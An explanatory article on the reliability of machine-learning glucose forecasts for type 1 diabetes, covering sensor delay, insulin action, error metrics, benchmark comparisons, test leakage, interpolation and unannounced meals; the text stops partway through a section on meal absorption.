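# How reliable machine-learning glucose forecasts are for diabetes management

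## Glucose sensors, insulin and what a forecast is

A glucose forecast is an estimate of a person's glucose level some minutes or hours from now. Software calculates it from the readings of a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that estimates glucose in the fluid under the skin, usually every five minutes. Many programs also use records of insulin and food. Phone apps display forecasts, some sensors sound an alarm when forecast glucose is too low, and some insulin pumps use forecasts to adjust delivery. Most of the research concerns type 1 diabetes, in which people must take insulin and a badly judged dose can cause harm within hours.

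### Insulin, and the harm of too much or too little

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues and limits how much the liver releases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. In *The management of type 1 diabetes in adults* (2025), a draft consensus report, the American Diabetes Association (ADA) and the European Association for the Study of Diabetes (EASD) estimate that about 9 million people have type 1 diabetes, between 5 and 10% of all people with diabetes.

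Insulin treatment combines a steady background supply, called basal insulin, with single doses called boluses. Basal insulin holds back the liver's glucose production overnight and between meals, and a bolus covers a meal or corrects high glucose. Some people inject long-acting insulin as their basal supply and rapid-acting insulin for boluses, while others wear a pump that infuses rapid-acting insulin all day and adds boluses on top. The daily amounts of basal and bolus insulin are often about equal. Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics*, analyzed the records of 192 adults on automated pumps, who averaged 20.1 units of basal and 20.8 units of bolus insulin a day.

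Too much insulin for a person's current food and activity can cause hypoglycemia, meaning glucose below 70 mg/dL, in well under an hour. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, list confusion, seizure, coma and death among the effects of a severe episode. The standard treatment is about 15 g of glucose by mouth, repeated every 15 minutes until the level recovers. Severe episodes remain common even with modern equipment. ADA and EASD cite a survey of adults with type 1 diabetes, 92% of them CGM users, in which 20% had needed another person's help at least once in the previous year. An estimated 25 to 30% of people with type 1 diabetes have lost some of their ability to feel when their glucose is getting low, and for them confusion may be the first sign.

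Hyperglycemia, glucose above 180 mg/dL, mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. This damage is slow enough that the ADA and EASD see no need to screen for it until five years after diagnosis. Ketoacidosis develops much faster. When insulin runs short, the body breaks down fat and makes acidic ketones, and the condition can become life-threatening within hours or days. An hour at 220 mg/dL usually does little harm, but an hour at 45 mg/dL may be an emergency. Two forecast errors of the same size can therefore differ greatly in the harm they cause.

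### What the sensor measures

A typical continuous glucose monitor (CGM) has a needle-shaped electrode that sits in the fatty tissue under the skin and reacts with glucose in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells. Glucose takes time to diffuse there from the blood, so the reading lags behind blood glucose. Scuffi (2014), in *Interstitium versus Blood Equilibrium in Glucose Concentration*, reviewed the experiments and found a delay of 5 to 25 minutes in the large majority. Part of the delay is physiological, and the rest comes from the instrument, including the filters that smooth its signal. The delay is hard to correct because it varies between people and, in the same person, can differ between rising and falling glucose. In a few experiments, interstitial glucose fell before blood glucose after an insulin dose, because nearby cells drew glucose from the interstitial fluid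 first.

The usual description of the physiological part is a single equation, which appears in *Limits to the Evaluation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* with a time constant τ of roughly 11 minutes:

τ × (rate of change of interstitial glucose) = blood glucose − interstitial glucose

If blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, the equation gives an interstitial glucose level 2 × 11 = 22 mg/dL above blood glucose. A perfect sensor would therefore still show 92 mg/dL when blood glucose reaches 70 mg/dL.

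Real sensors add their own error. Manufacturers report it as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average gap between the sensor reading and a reference measurement, as a percentage of the reference. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* reports a MARD of about 7.8% for the FreeStyle Libre 3 and 8.2% for the Dexcom G7, two widely used sensors, against laboratory measurements. The Sinocare iCan i3 had a MARD of 17.2% in home use, but that study used fingerstick meters as the reference, and these have errors too.

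A low average error across many sensors can hide individual sensors that are much less accurate. *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety* describes a 71-person trial of the Yuwell CT3 with an average error of 9.1%, yet about one sensor in eleven was off by more than 20% on average. Accuracy also tends to be worst when glucose is low, which is when it matters most. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a study of diabetes emergencies, found an error of 13.9% below 70 mg/dL and 7.7% above 250 mg/dL, although only 65 of the paired readings were in the low range. The error was larger on the first day of wear than afterwards.

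Researchers usually score a forecast against the later CGM reading, because taking blood samples every five minutes is impractical outside a clinic. The forecast is therefore subject to the sensor's delay and measurement error. If the sensor runs 10 minutes behind, a 30-minute forecast of its reading describes blood glucose only about 20 minutes ahead. Even a program that predicted every reading exactly would reproduce the sensor's errors. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia*, a study of a forecasting app, describes two smaller delays. The latest reading may already be some minutes old when the user looks, and forecasts often lag behind the glucose changes they are meant to predict.

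### Why hours matter

A healthy pancreas releases insulin directly into the vein that feeds the liver, and the insulin level in the blood peaks 15 to 30 minutes after a meal begins. Insulin delivered under the skin must first be absorbed into the bloodstream. ADA and EASD place the peak action of rapid-acting insulin at around 120 minutes. Other sources place it earlier. *Proteomic Changes to the Updated Discovery of Engineered Insulin and Its Analogs* gives 45 to 90 minutes for insulin aspart, a common rapid-acting type, with a total duration of 3 to 5 hours. Published figures differ partly because the insulin level in the blood peaks before the effect on glucose does.

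Insulin on board is the estimated amount of insulin already given that has yet to act. A simple way to compute it treats the tissue under the skin as two compartments that a dose passes through in turn, each with the same time constant τ. The fraction still under the skin after t minutes is

(1 + t/τ) × e^(−t/τ)

With τ set at 55 minutes for illustration, 90% of the dose has yet to reach the blood after 30 minutes, 36% after two hours and 7% after four. The tenth absorbed in the first half hour has barely begun to lower glucose, so a 30-minute forecast would look much the same after the right dose as after double that dose. For this reason, Namazi and Shakeri follow glucose for four hours when they test whether a model predicts the effect of insulin.

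Because insulin acts slowly, a person who sees high glucose an hour after a bolus may take another while most of the first has still to work. This is known as stacking, and the combined doses can cause low glucose later. Fat and protein can also delay the rise in glucose after a meal, so the full effect of a meal and its bolus may take three hours or more to appear.

### Inputs, output and horizon

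A forecast is defined by its inputs, its output and its prediction horizon. The inputs always include past glucose, often include past insulin and recorded carbohydrate, and sometimes include physical activity. The output is the predicted glucose, either at one future moment or over the whole period up to it. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the model predicts, most often 30 or 60 minutes in published work. Two models with the same horizon may still not be directly comparable if only one received the carbohydrate record.

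The largest difference of this kind is whether the model is given future meals and doses. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues describe two modes in which the same model can run. In forecasting mode, future meals and doses are unknown, and their version assumes that the person will eat nothing and take no bolus within the horizon, and that basal delivery will stay at its present rate. In what they call intervention-informed mode, the user supplies the future meals and doses, and the model predicts the glucose that should follow. A live alarm has to work in forecasting mode, except for any meals or doses the wearer announces in advance. Someone deciding on a dose needs intervention-informed mode, to see the predicted effect of the dose they are considering. If the person then takes a different dose, the output is a counterfactual forecast, and no sensor reading can show whether it was right.

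At short horizons, the choice of mode may barely affect the scores. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues compared the two modes on three days of data per person and found a typical error of about 31 mg/dL at 60 minutes in both. Within an hour either side of meals and boluses, the errors were still close, at 36.7 mg/dL with future inputs supplied and 37.8 mg/dL without. The modes differ only when a meal or bolus falls inside the horizon, and one that arrives halfway through an hour has little time to act before the hour ends. Nearly every four-hour forecast on an ordinary day would span a meal or a dose, so the similar scores at one hour are weak evidence about longer horizons.

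### The families of model

The simplest baseline is the persistence forecast, also called zero-order hold, which predicts that glucose will stay at its latest reading. It needs no training and doesn't use insulin or food data, so a more elaborate model is useful only if its forecasts are more accurate.

Linear models predict glucose as a weighted sum of recent readings and, where available, insulin and carbohydrate data. One common type, ARIMAX, can predict one step ahead and then use that prediction as an input to predict the next step.

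Recurrent networks are neural networks that process the history one reading at a time and keep a running summary of it. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a widely used design. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, instead compare all parts of the history with one another at once and learn how much weight to give each.

Developers of pretrained time-series models train a large network, often a transformer, on large numbers of sequences from fields such as electricity demand and retail sales, then apply it to glucose with little or no further training. Such a model can forecast for a new user immediately, but some accept only past glucose readings as input, not insulin doses.

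Physiological models start from equations that describe the body. The Hovorka model, which Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues used, has separate parts for carbohydrate digestion, insulin absorption from under the skin, and glucose itself, which insulin affects in three ways. Its 15 parameters represent quantities such as how fast the body clears insulin. Fitting eight parameters to a week of the person's own data reduced the typical 60-minute error in forecasting mode from 70.8 mg/dL with standard values to 30.8 mg/dL.

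Differences between families of learned models tend to be smaller. Namazi and Shakeri compared several on records from DCLP3, a trial of an automated pump system in people aged 14 to 71. At 60 minutes the error was 27.9 mg/dL for persistence, which assumes glucose will not change, 24.4 for ARIMAX, 23.4 for a transformer and 22.3 for a GRU. The GRU's error was about a fifth lower than that of persistence.

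### Three measures of error

All of the forecast errors above are root mean squared errors. Write ŷ for a forecast, y for the glucose that the sensor later measured, and n for the number of forecasts. The three common measures are:

RMSE = √( sum of (ŷ − y)² / n )

Mean absolute error = sum of |ŷ − y| / n

Mean absolute relative difference = 100% × sum of ( |ŷ − y| / y ) / n

Four forecasts are enough to show how they differ.

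| Forecast (mg/dL) | Measured (mg/dL) | Absolute error (mg/dL) | Squared error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 140 | 150 | 10 | 100 | 6.7% |
| 190 | 200 | 10 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 66.7% |

The mean absolute error is 17.5 mg/dL, the RMSE is 21.8 mg/dL and the mean absolute relative difference is 22.1%. One large miss, a case of hypoglycemia that the model forecast as normal glucose, accounts for 84% of the squared error used to calculate the RMSE. It also weighs heavily in the mean absolute relative difference, because the error is divided by a low measured value.

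Readers comparing papers need to check what each one averaged over. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues report an error of 30.8 mg/dL for their eight-parameter model when they score only the prediction at 60 minutes. The error for the same model on the same data is 11.4 mg/dL when they average over every step of the hour, because the early steps are easy to predict. Many European papers also report glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL.

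### Four uses of a forecast

In the mildest use of a forecast, an app shows the expected path of glucose and leaves the person to decide how to respond. An alarm goes further and interrupts the wearer when the forecast crosses a threshold. Many CGMs already offer such predictive alerts. For an alarm, the exact number matters less than whether the warning comes early enough to eat something, and whether false alarms are rare enough that people keep it switched on.

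Forecasts have to meet a higher standard when they are used to suggest insulin doses for a person to confirm. Ordinary bolus calculators, now built into many pumps and some connected insulin pens, calculate a dose from fixed personal ratios, the planned carbohydrate and the current glucose level, and can allow for insulin still active from earlier doses. An adviser built on forecasts would instead compare the predicted results of several doses, so its model has to predict the effect of insulin accurately over hours. The person can still reject a wrong suggestion, but only if they recognize that it is wrong.

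Automated insulin delivery (AID) combines a CGM, a pump and a control algorithm to dose insulin without anyone confirming each dose. Many of these algorithms use glucose predictions to set their next action. Control-IQ, a commercial system, adjusts basal insulin, suspends delivery when it predicts a low and gives correction boluses automatically. Most current systems still need the wearer to announce meals. A wrong forecast leads directly to a wrong dose, within the pump's limits. The algorithm can reduce later delivery at its next reading, but it cannot remove insulin it has already given.

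## How forecast error grows from minutes to hours

Glucose usually changes by only a few mg/dL in five minutes, but a meal can raise it by 100 mg/dL within two hours. Forecast error therefore grows with the prediction horizon, as the latest reading becomes a poorer guide to future glucose. The growth slows after a few hours because a person's glucose stays within a certain range, and a model can always predict that person's average.

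### Why error rises and then levels off

Suppose a person's glucose readings have mean μ and standard deviation s, the typical distance of a reading from the mean. Let r be the autocorrelation, the correlation between readings separated by the forecast horizon. It is close to 1 at five minutes and falls toward 0 at longer horizons as meals, insulin and activity intervene. For simplicity, assume that μ, s and r don't depend on the time of day.

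A persistence forecast repeats the current reading, so its error is the change in glucose over the horizon. The variance of the difference between the two readings is s² + s² − 2rs². Taking the square root gives

Persistence RMSE = s√(2(1 − r))

A better forecast starts from the average and adds only a fraction b of the current reading's distance from it. Its mean squared error is s²(1 − 2br + b²), which is smallest when b equals r. The best linear forecast from the last reading is therefore μ + r × (current glucose − μ), and its error is

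Linear RMSE = s√(1 − r²)

For someone with an average glucose of 150 mg/dL and a current reading of 240, this forecast is 231 when r is 0.9 and 159 when r is 0.1. The forecast moves closer to the average as the horizon lengthens.

The table works through an illustrative case, with s set at 60 mg/dL and made-up but plausible values of r. Errors are in mg/dL.

| Horizon | r | Linear forecast | Persistence | Always predicting the average |
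|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.9 | 26 | 27 | 60 |
| 60 minutes | 0.75 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| 120 minutes | 0.45 | 54 | 63 | 60 |
| 240 minutes | 0.1 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Most of the growth in the linear forecast's error comes in the first two hours. By four hours the current reading has almost no predictive value, and the error has levelled off at s. Persistence keeps getting worse, and once r drops below 0.5 it is less accurate than predicting the average. Its error approaches 1.41 × s, or 85 mg/dL here, as the current and future readings become unrelated.

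Real models can beat the linear formula because they also use the recent trend, insulin and food. But if a model has no information about what will change glucose before the forecast horizon, its error still ends up near s.

### Measuring skill

Both formulas are proportional to s, so a person whose glucose swings half as widely has half the forecast error, even if the model is no better. Skill corrects for this by comparing a model with a simple baseline on the same data:

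Skill over persistence = 1 − (model RMSE / persistence RMSE)

Skill over the average = 1 − (model RMSE / s)

A skill of 0% means the forecast was as accurate as the baseline, and 100% would mean it was perfect. A negative value means the baseline was better.

As the forecast horizon lengthens, skill over persistence can rise while skill over the average falls. In the illustrative case, the linear forecast's skill over persistence rises from 3% at 30 minutes to 26% at four hours, while its skill over the average falls from 56% to less than 1%. A four-hour forecast that is 26% better than persistence may therefore be little better than predicting the person's average. Papers commonly include persistence as a baseline but seldom include the average.

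### The first hour

*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public comparison of models at short horizons. It draws on MetaboNet, a collection of 13 public datasets from 1,895 people with type 1 diabetes. It excludes four datasets with incomplete carbohydrate records. It also excludes people who inject their insulin, because a long-acting dose works for longer than the 15 hours of history available to the models. Of the roughly 1,240 people in the remaining nine datasets, 845 came from a study of Loop, an open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) system. Many of the readings therefore come from people whose pumps were already adjusting insulin in response to their glucose.

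About 10% of the people in each dataset appeared only in the test set. For another 10%, the models could train on the first half of each person's record and were tested on the second half. The researchers compared eight methods, ranging from persistence to GluForecast, a transformer they built for the benchmark. The table gives the RMSE in mg/dL at the exact horizon for four of them. Linear extrapolation extends the slope of the last 15 minutes, and ridge regression is a linear model that uses two hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data.

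| Horizon | Persistence | Linear extrapolation | Ridge regression | GluForecast | GluForecast's skill over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 37% |
| 15 minutes | 15.1 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 31% |
| 30 minutes | 26.3 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 24% |
| 45 minutes | 34.8 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 21% |
| 60 minutes | 41.5 | 60.9 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 20% |

At 30 minutes, the error is 19.95 mg/dL for GluForecast and 26.28 mg/dL for persistence. GluForecast's error grows more slowly toward the end of the hour, rising by 9.6 mg/dL between 15 and 30 minutes and by 5.8 mg/dL between 45 and 60 minutes.

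Skill over persistence falls here as the horizon lengthens, whereas it rose in the illustrative case, probably because the one-reading formula ignores the trend. Glucose that has been rising for 15 minutes tends to keep rising for a few more, so the trend helps a model most at the shortest horizons. Linear extrapolation beats persistence up to 15 minutes, but by an hour its error is almost 50% larger than that of persistence, because most rises and falls have slowed or reversed by then.

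Error depended much less on the choice of learned model than on the forecast horizon. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older type of recurrent network, had a 30-minute error of 20.1 mg/dL, almost the same as GluForecast's. Ridge regression, with only about a thousand fitted parameters, achieved two-thirds of GluForecast's improvement over persistence.

Including a person's earlier data in the training set also made little difference. GluForecast's 30-minute error was 20.1 mg/dL for new people and 19.7 mg/dL for people whose earlier data was included. The error of persistence, which requires no training, differed by about the same amount between the two groups, so the second group probably had slightly steadier glucose. However, Jeffries and colleagues did not design any of the models to adapt to individuals, and a model fitted to each person might benefit more from that person's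 earlier data.

### Two to four hours

Far fewer studies forecast beyond an hour. Karagoz, Breton and El Fathi (2025) tested five transformers at horizons of up to four hours in *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Models for Multi-Horizon Blood Glucose Prediction*. They trained the models on glucose, bolus and carbohydrate data from 80% of the 112 people in their copy of the DCLP3 pump trial. They tested the models on about 11 other DCLP3 participants and on all 12 people in OhioT1DM, a public dataset collected with a different pump and sensor. The table shows the lowest errors on OhioT1DM, in mg/dL. DLinear is a simple linear model.

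| Horizon | Persistence | DLinear | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25.6 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| 60 minutes | 40.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| 120 minutes | 60.5 | 37.5 | 36.1 |
| 240 minutes | 77.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 |

The persistence column is close to the illustrative 27, 42, 63 and 80 mg/dL, so the simple formula describes real glucose fairly well. On DCLP3, the best transformer's errors were similar at the first three horizons and 43.6 mg/dL at four hours.

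In the table, the best transformer has a skill over persistence of about 40% at every horizon, twice what GluForecast achieved at one hour. Much of that advantage is probably an artifact of scoring. Lu, Wagle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction* that Karagoz and colleagues averaged the squared error over every step up to the horizon, including the easy early ones. But the persistence errors Karagoz and colleagues report at 30 and 60 minutes almost match those in MetaboNet-Bench, which scores only the final step, so they appear to have scored persistence at the final step and the learned models over every step.

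Rescoring the MetaboNet-Bench results over every step gives an estimate of the size of the effect. Persistence's 60-minute error falls from 41.5 to 28.5 mg/dL, and GluForecast's from 33.2 to 22.2. If the persistence error on OhioT1DM shrinks in the same proportion, the best transformer's skill at one hour is about 12%. At four hours, a curve drawn through the published persistence errors averages about 57 mg/dL, which gives a skill of just under 20%. The same issue may affect a result from the previous section. Namazi and Shakeri's 60-minute persistence error on DCLP3 was 27.9 mg/dL, while Karagoz and colleagues report 44.4 for the same trial. Persistence has no settings to tune, so the gap must come from the scoring or the choice of data, and averaging over the hour would account for most of it.

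DLinear and the transformers can be compared more safely, since both were trained on data and scored by the same rule. The best transformer's error was only about 4% lower than DLinear's at each horizon.

How much history a model needs depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Karagoz and colleagues gave each model 4, 12 or 24 hours of history, or a full week. For PatchTST, a transformer that splits the history into short segments, a week of history instead of four hours cut the error of four-hour forecasts on OhioT1DM from 52.9 to 46.5 mg/dL. Most of that benefit came from the first 24 hours of history. The longer history made PatchTST's 30-minute forecasts slightly worse. Crossformer, another transformer, hardly improved at four hours with more history, and its error stayed at about 47.5 mg/dL.

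Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *GlucoAgent*, which compared forecasts made from 12 hours of glucose history with forecasts made from a person's full record, typically five or six days. Using the full record lowered the error of Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series model, by 1.1 mg/dL at 30 minutes and by 6.2 mg/dL at two hours. The test set had only nine people, none with type 1 diabetes, but the result fits the formula. As r falls, the best forecast relies less on the latest reading and more on the person's average, which can be estimated much better from a few days of data than from a few hours. The longer record may also reveal daily habits, such as the usual time of lunch.

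### Pretrained models

In *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately pretrained time-series models forecast glucose on eight public datasets. Their type 1 group had 145 adults, and they excluded periods when an automated system controlled insulin delivery. The models received only past glucose readings. The researchers tested each pretrained model as supplied and again after fine-tuning, a short period of further training on glucose data.

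The table shows some of the results, in mg/dL, for the type 1 group with 24 hours of history. Elastic Net is another linear model, trained only on glucose.

| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 12.7 | 21.0 | 33.7 |
| Elastic Net | 10.2 | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Mini, as supplied | 11.3 | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Mini, fine-tuned | 10.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
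| TimesFM-2.5, as supplied | 10.0 | 17.6 | 29.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the smaller Chronos model was less accurate than Elastic Net. TimesFM-2.5 was slightly more accurate than Elastic Net when it had 24 hours of glucose history, but with only four hours its two-hour error was 33.7 mg/dL, no better than persistence. Fine-tuning made the Chronos model about as accurate as the best models tested, and it improved forecasts by a similar percentage for people whose data was not used in the fine-tuning. Even so, the fine-tuned model's two-hour error was only 13% below that of persistence and less than 3% below that of Elastic Net.

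These errors are much lower than those in the earlier tables, but so is the error of persistence. The main reason is probably that Zhang and colleagues calculated an RMSE for each forecast window and then averaged the results. This gives less weight to the worst windows, so it can hide the rare large misses that matter most for safety. For example, if nine windows have an error of 10 mg/dL and one has an error of 100, the average is 19 mg/dL, while the RMSE over all the windows together is 33.

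Newer systems are also designed to use more of a person's records. GlucoAgent, built by Sun and colleagues, uses a large language model to write and run a new analysis for each forecast. With data on glucose, meals, heart rate and activity, its error was 16.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 26.5 at two hours, compared with 20.4 and 38.0 for persistence. Chronos-2, given similar data, had errors of 17.2 and 26.9. Nobody in the test set had type 1 diabetes, so the study cannot show how well the approach handles injected or pumped insulin.

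### Supplying future meals and doses

Much of the error over several hours presumably comes from meals and doses that happen after the forecast. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues found that supplying these future inputs barely changed the error, but they tested forecasts only up to 60 minutes ahead. Even when they chose the best set of fitted parameters for each person, knowing the future inputs lowered the typical 60-minute error around meals and boluses by just over 1%, from 36.72 to 36.22 mg/dL.

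The short horizon is one reason. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues also found that recorded meal and bolus times often did not match the glucose changes that followed. If someone logs lunch 20 minutes late, a model that uses the logged time will predict the rise too late. Perfect knowledge of future meals might therefore help more than this experiment suggests, but people's actual records are often inaccurate.

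In principle, knowing future meals and doses could help much more at two or four hours, because it could lower the level at which the error flattens out. If meals and doses explained half the variance of glucose in the illustrative case, which is only an assumption, the error of a model that used them perfectly would level off at 60 × √0.5, or 42 mg/dL, instead of 60. A low error with recorded doses would not prove that the model could predict the effect of a different dose.

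Past insulin and carbohydrate records also help only slightly. Jeffries and colleagues trained five models with and without them. At 30 minutes, adding both lowered GluForecast's error from 20.66 to 19.95 mg/dL, the largest gain of the five, and lowered ridge regression's error by only 0.13 mg/dL. Insulin records usually helped more than carbohydrate records, perhaps because pumps record insulin automatically while people log food by hand, often incompletely.

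Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues suspect that short-term forecasts are approaching a practical limit on accuracy, set by sensor delay, variable insulin absorption and unrecorded events. The small differences between models in MetaboNet-Bench are consistent with this. They are weaker evidence of a limit at horizons of several hours, where better records of food and activity can improve forecasts more.

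### Errors in the test itself

Lu and colleagues reviewed 67 papers on deep learning for glucose prediction, published between 2018 and 2025. The best 30-minute RMSE ranged from below 5 mg/dL to above 25. Some of this spread comes from real differences between people and models, and some from faulty tests. About a quarter of the papers had public code, and more than half used OhioT1DM, a dataset of 12 people.

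The most serious fault is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Misplon, Saini and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in *Comment on Martínez-Delgado et al. Using Absorption Models for Insulin and Carbohydrates*. The original 2021 study reported one-hour errors as low as 9 mg/dL. The researchers had cut each person's record into two-hour windows that started five minutes apart, then randomly assigned 60% of the windows to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. A window from 9:00 to 10:55 could therefore be used for training and the overlapping window from 9:05 to 11:00 for testing.

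Windows that start five minutes apart are nearly identical, and so are the glucose values to be predicted from them. A model that memorized the value for the first window would already have the reading from five minutes before the one it must predict for the second. If 60% of windows are randomly assigned to training, there is an 84% chance that at least one of a test window's two nearest neighbors is in the training set, so the test mostly measures memorization.

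Misplon and colleagues obtained the original code and reran it, getting errors of about 9 to 15 mg/dL for the seven versions of the model. They then trained on the first 60% of the data and tested on the last 20%, leaving everything else unchanged. The errors rose to between 68 and 89 mg/dL, and the version that had looked best came second to last. Persistence, which assumes glucose will not change, had an error of 43 mg/dL on the same data, lower than all seven versions.

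Comparing this result with a persistence forecast would have raised suspicion. At one hour, an error of 9 mg/dL is 79% lower than the persistence error of 43 mg/dL, while the best model in MetaboNet-Bench reduced error by 20% relative to persistence. Splitting the data by time or by person prevents this kind of leak, and the larger recent studies do one or both.

### Steadier people and simulated patients

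Forecast errors tend to be lower in people with steadier glucose, even when the test is sound. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to score persistence, which predicts that glucose will stay at its current level, in two groups. At two hours, its error was 33.7 mg/dL in people with type 1 diabetes and 15.7 mg/dL in a group with type 2 diabetes or no diabetes. A poor model tested on the second group could therefore have a lower error than an excellent model tested on the first.

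Forecast error also varies widely between people with type 1 diabetes. Neumann (2025) chose the best model for each person and found 30-minute errors ranging from 10.5 to 32.3 mg/dL. The eight models that Lu and colleagues rebuilt had higher errors for people who spent less time in range. Jeffries and colleagues found markedly higher errors in people under 20. OhioT1DM includes only 12 people, so one or two unusual participants can noticeably shift the average. Users whose glucose is harder to control than the participants' can expect larger errors than the published ones.

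Simulated patients can make forecasting easier still. A simulator generates glucose from equations, and the researcher has an exact record of every meal and dose. The data include no forgotten snacks, failing infusion sets or stressful days unless someone adds them. A model trained on these data may be learning the simulator's equations. That is useful for testing an idea, but the model's error on simulated patients is weak evidence of its error in daily life.

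### Interpolated readings

Some sensors record glucose every 15 minutes instead of every five, and all of them sometimes lose data. Researchers often fill the gaps by interpolation, drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. The later reading may come from after the time the forecast is made, so this can give the model a little information about the future.

Suppose a sensor records glucose at 9:00 and 9:15, and the researcher fills in 9:05 and 9:10 along a straight line between the two readings. The 9:05 value then depends partly on the 9:15 reading, which a live system would not yet have. A model can extend the line from 9:00 through 9:05 and recover the 9:15 reading exactly, so its 30-minute forecast from 9:05 is really a 20-minute forecast from 9:15. In the same way, a 30-minute forecast from 9:10 is really a 25-minute forecast, while one from 9:00 is still a full 30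 minutes.

On MetaboNet-Bench, GluForecast's errors at 20, 25 and 30 minutes were 13.8, 17.0 and 20.0 mg/dL, and an equal mix of the three has an RMSE of 17.1 mg/dL. We can therefore roughly estimate that interpolating 15-minute readings would lower a 30-minute error by about 14% and, by a similar calculation, a one-hour error by about 5%. The errors would fall slightly further because interpolated target values are smoother than real readings.

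Interpolation fills a gap using the reading after it, so longer gaps leak more future information into the forecasts. Jeffries and colleagues interpolated gaps of up to 30 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues gaps of up to two hours, so some of their reported errors may be a little too low. *Interpretable Multihorizon Glucose Forecasting for Assessing Nutritional Information Impact* describes a stricter method, which filled short gaps in the test data by repeating the last reading, as a live system could, and scored forecasts only against real measurements.

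Interpolation may contribute to the very low errors that some models achieve on HUPA-UCM, a small public dataset that contributes 22 people to MetaboNet, but it probably doesn't explain them fully. If the five-minute series fills in readings taken 15 minutes apart, then by the estimate above, interpolation would lower a 30-minute error of 20 mg/dL to about 17. An error of 5 mg/dL would need another cause as well, such as overlapping training and test windows or unusually steady glucose. Rescoring the same models on the original readings, with training and test data split by time and a persistence forecast for comparison, would separate these causes.

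## Unannounced meals and other events the model cannot see

An unannounced meal is one that someone eats without entering it into the system beforehand or at the time. The glucose readings before the meal may give no sign of it. Such meals are common. In *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring-based meal detection algorithms in young healthy adults* (Höchsmann, Weber and colleagues, 2026), volunteers in a diet trial left at least one meal unlogged on nearly half of the days they recorded. People with type 1 diabetes have a stronger reason to enter their food, because their mealtime insulin depends on it. But *A Deep Learning Framework for Automatic Meal Detection and Estimation* (Daniels, Herrero and Georgiou, 2022) cites several studies in which they often took that insulin late or not at all.

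### Same inputs, same forecast

A trained model gives identical forecasts for identical inputs. A person's glucose, insulin and food records might match exactly up to 3:00 on two afternoons, but on one of them the person eats a snack at 3:05 and doesn't log it. The model makes the same forecast at 3:00 on both afternoons, so it must be wrong on at least one. A larger network or more training data cannot fix this, because the inputs don't show on which afternoon the person will eat the snack.

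Training can only find the forecast with the lowest average error across both kinds of afternoon. Suppose that a meal follows these inputs with probability p, and that it raises glucose by D mg/dL at the forecast horizon. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of the two outcomes:

Best forecast = glucose without a meal + p × D

RMSE = D × √(p(1 − p))

If the chance of a snack (p) is 10% and the snack would raise glucose by 60 mg/dL (D), the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 6 mg/dL above the no-meal level. It is 6 mg/dL too high on the nine afternoons out of ten without a snack and 54 mg/dL too low on the tenth. These errors average to zero, and the RMSE is 18 mg/dL. A model trained to minimize absolute error would forecast the median outcome, which is the no-meal level, so it would be 60 mg/dL too low on the tenth afternoon.

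### Do habits make meals predictable?

Most people, however, eat at fairly regular times, so a model that receives the time of day can learn to forecast differently at noon than at 3:00, even when recent glucose is the same. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies, describes a network that predicted each person's next mealtimes from 48 hours of pump records. The network beat simpler methods even for people who ate irregularly.

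Data on when a person usually eats can improve the forecast, but most of the uncertainty remains. Suppose someone starts lunch at 12:30 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. If they haven't eaten by noon, the chance that they will start in the next half hour is about 41%. With D still at 60 mg/dL, a model that uses this probability has an RMSE of 29 mg/dL, compared with 35 mg/dL for a model that assumes the usual 10% regardless of the time. Accounting for the habit removes about a sixth of the error, but the forecast at noon is still worse than the one at 3:00 because uncertainty is greatest when the chance of a meal is close to 50%.

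A strong mealtime habit also makes the forecast too high when the person breaks it. If lunch follows 80% of the time, the best forecast is 48 mg/dL above the no-meal level, so it is 48 mg/dL too high on a day when the person skips lunch. Insulin given based on that forecast would cover a meal the person didn't eat.

Simulations can overstate how useful habits are. In *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas*, Ramkissoon, Herrero and colleagues (2018) tested a meal detector on simulated adults who ate at more regular times than most real people do, with a standard deviation of only 10 minutes.

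### A 60 g meal, step by step

Once the meal has begun, the inputs do start to differ from those of a day without it, but slowly. The Hovorka model, the physiological model introduced earlier, passes carbohydrate through two compartments in turn before it reaches the blood. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues list a standard time constant of 40 minutes for this process, so the share absorbed t minutes after eating is

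1 − (1 + t/40) × e^(−t/40)

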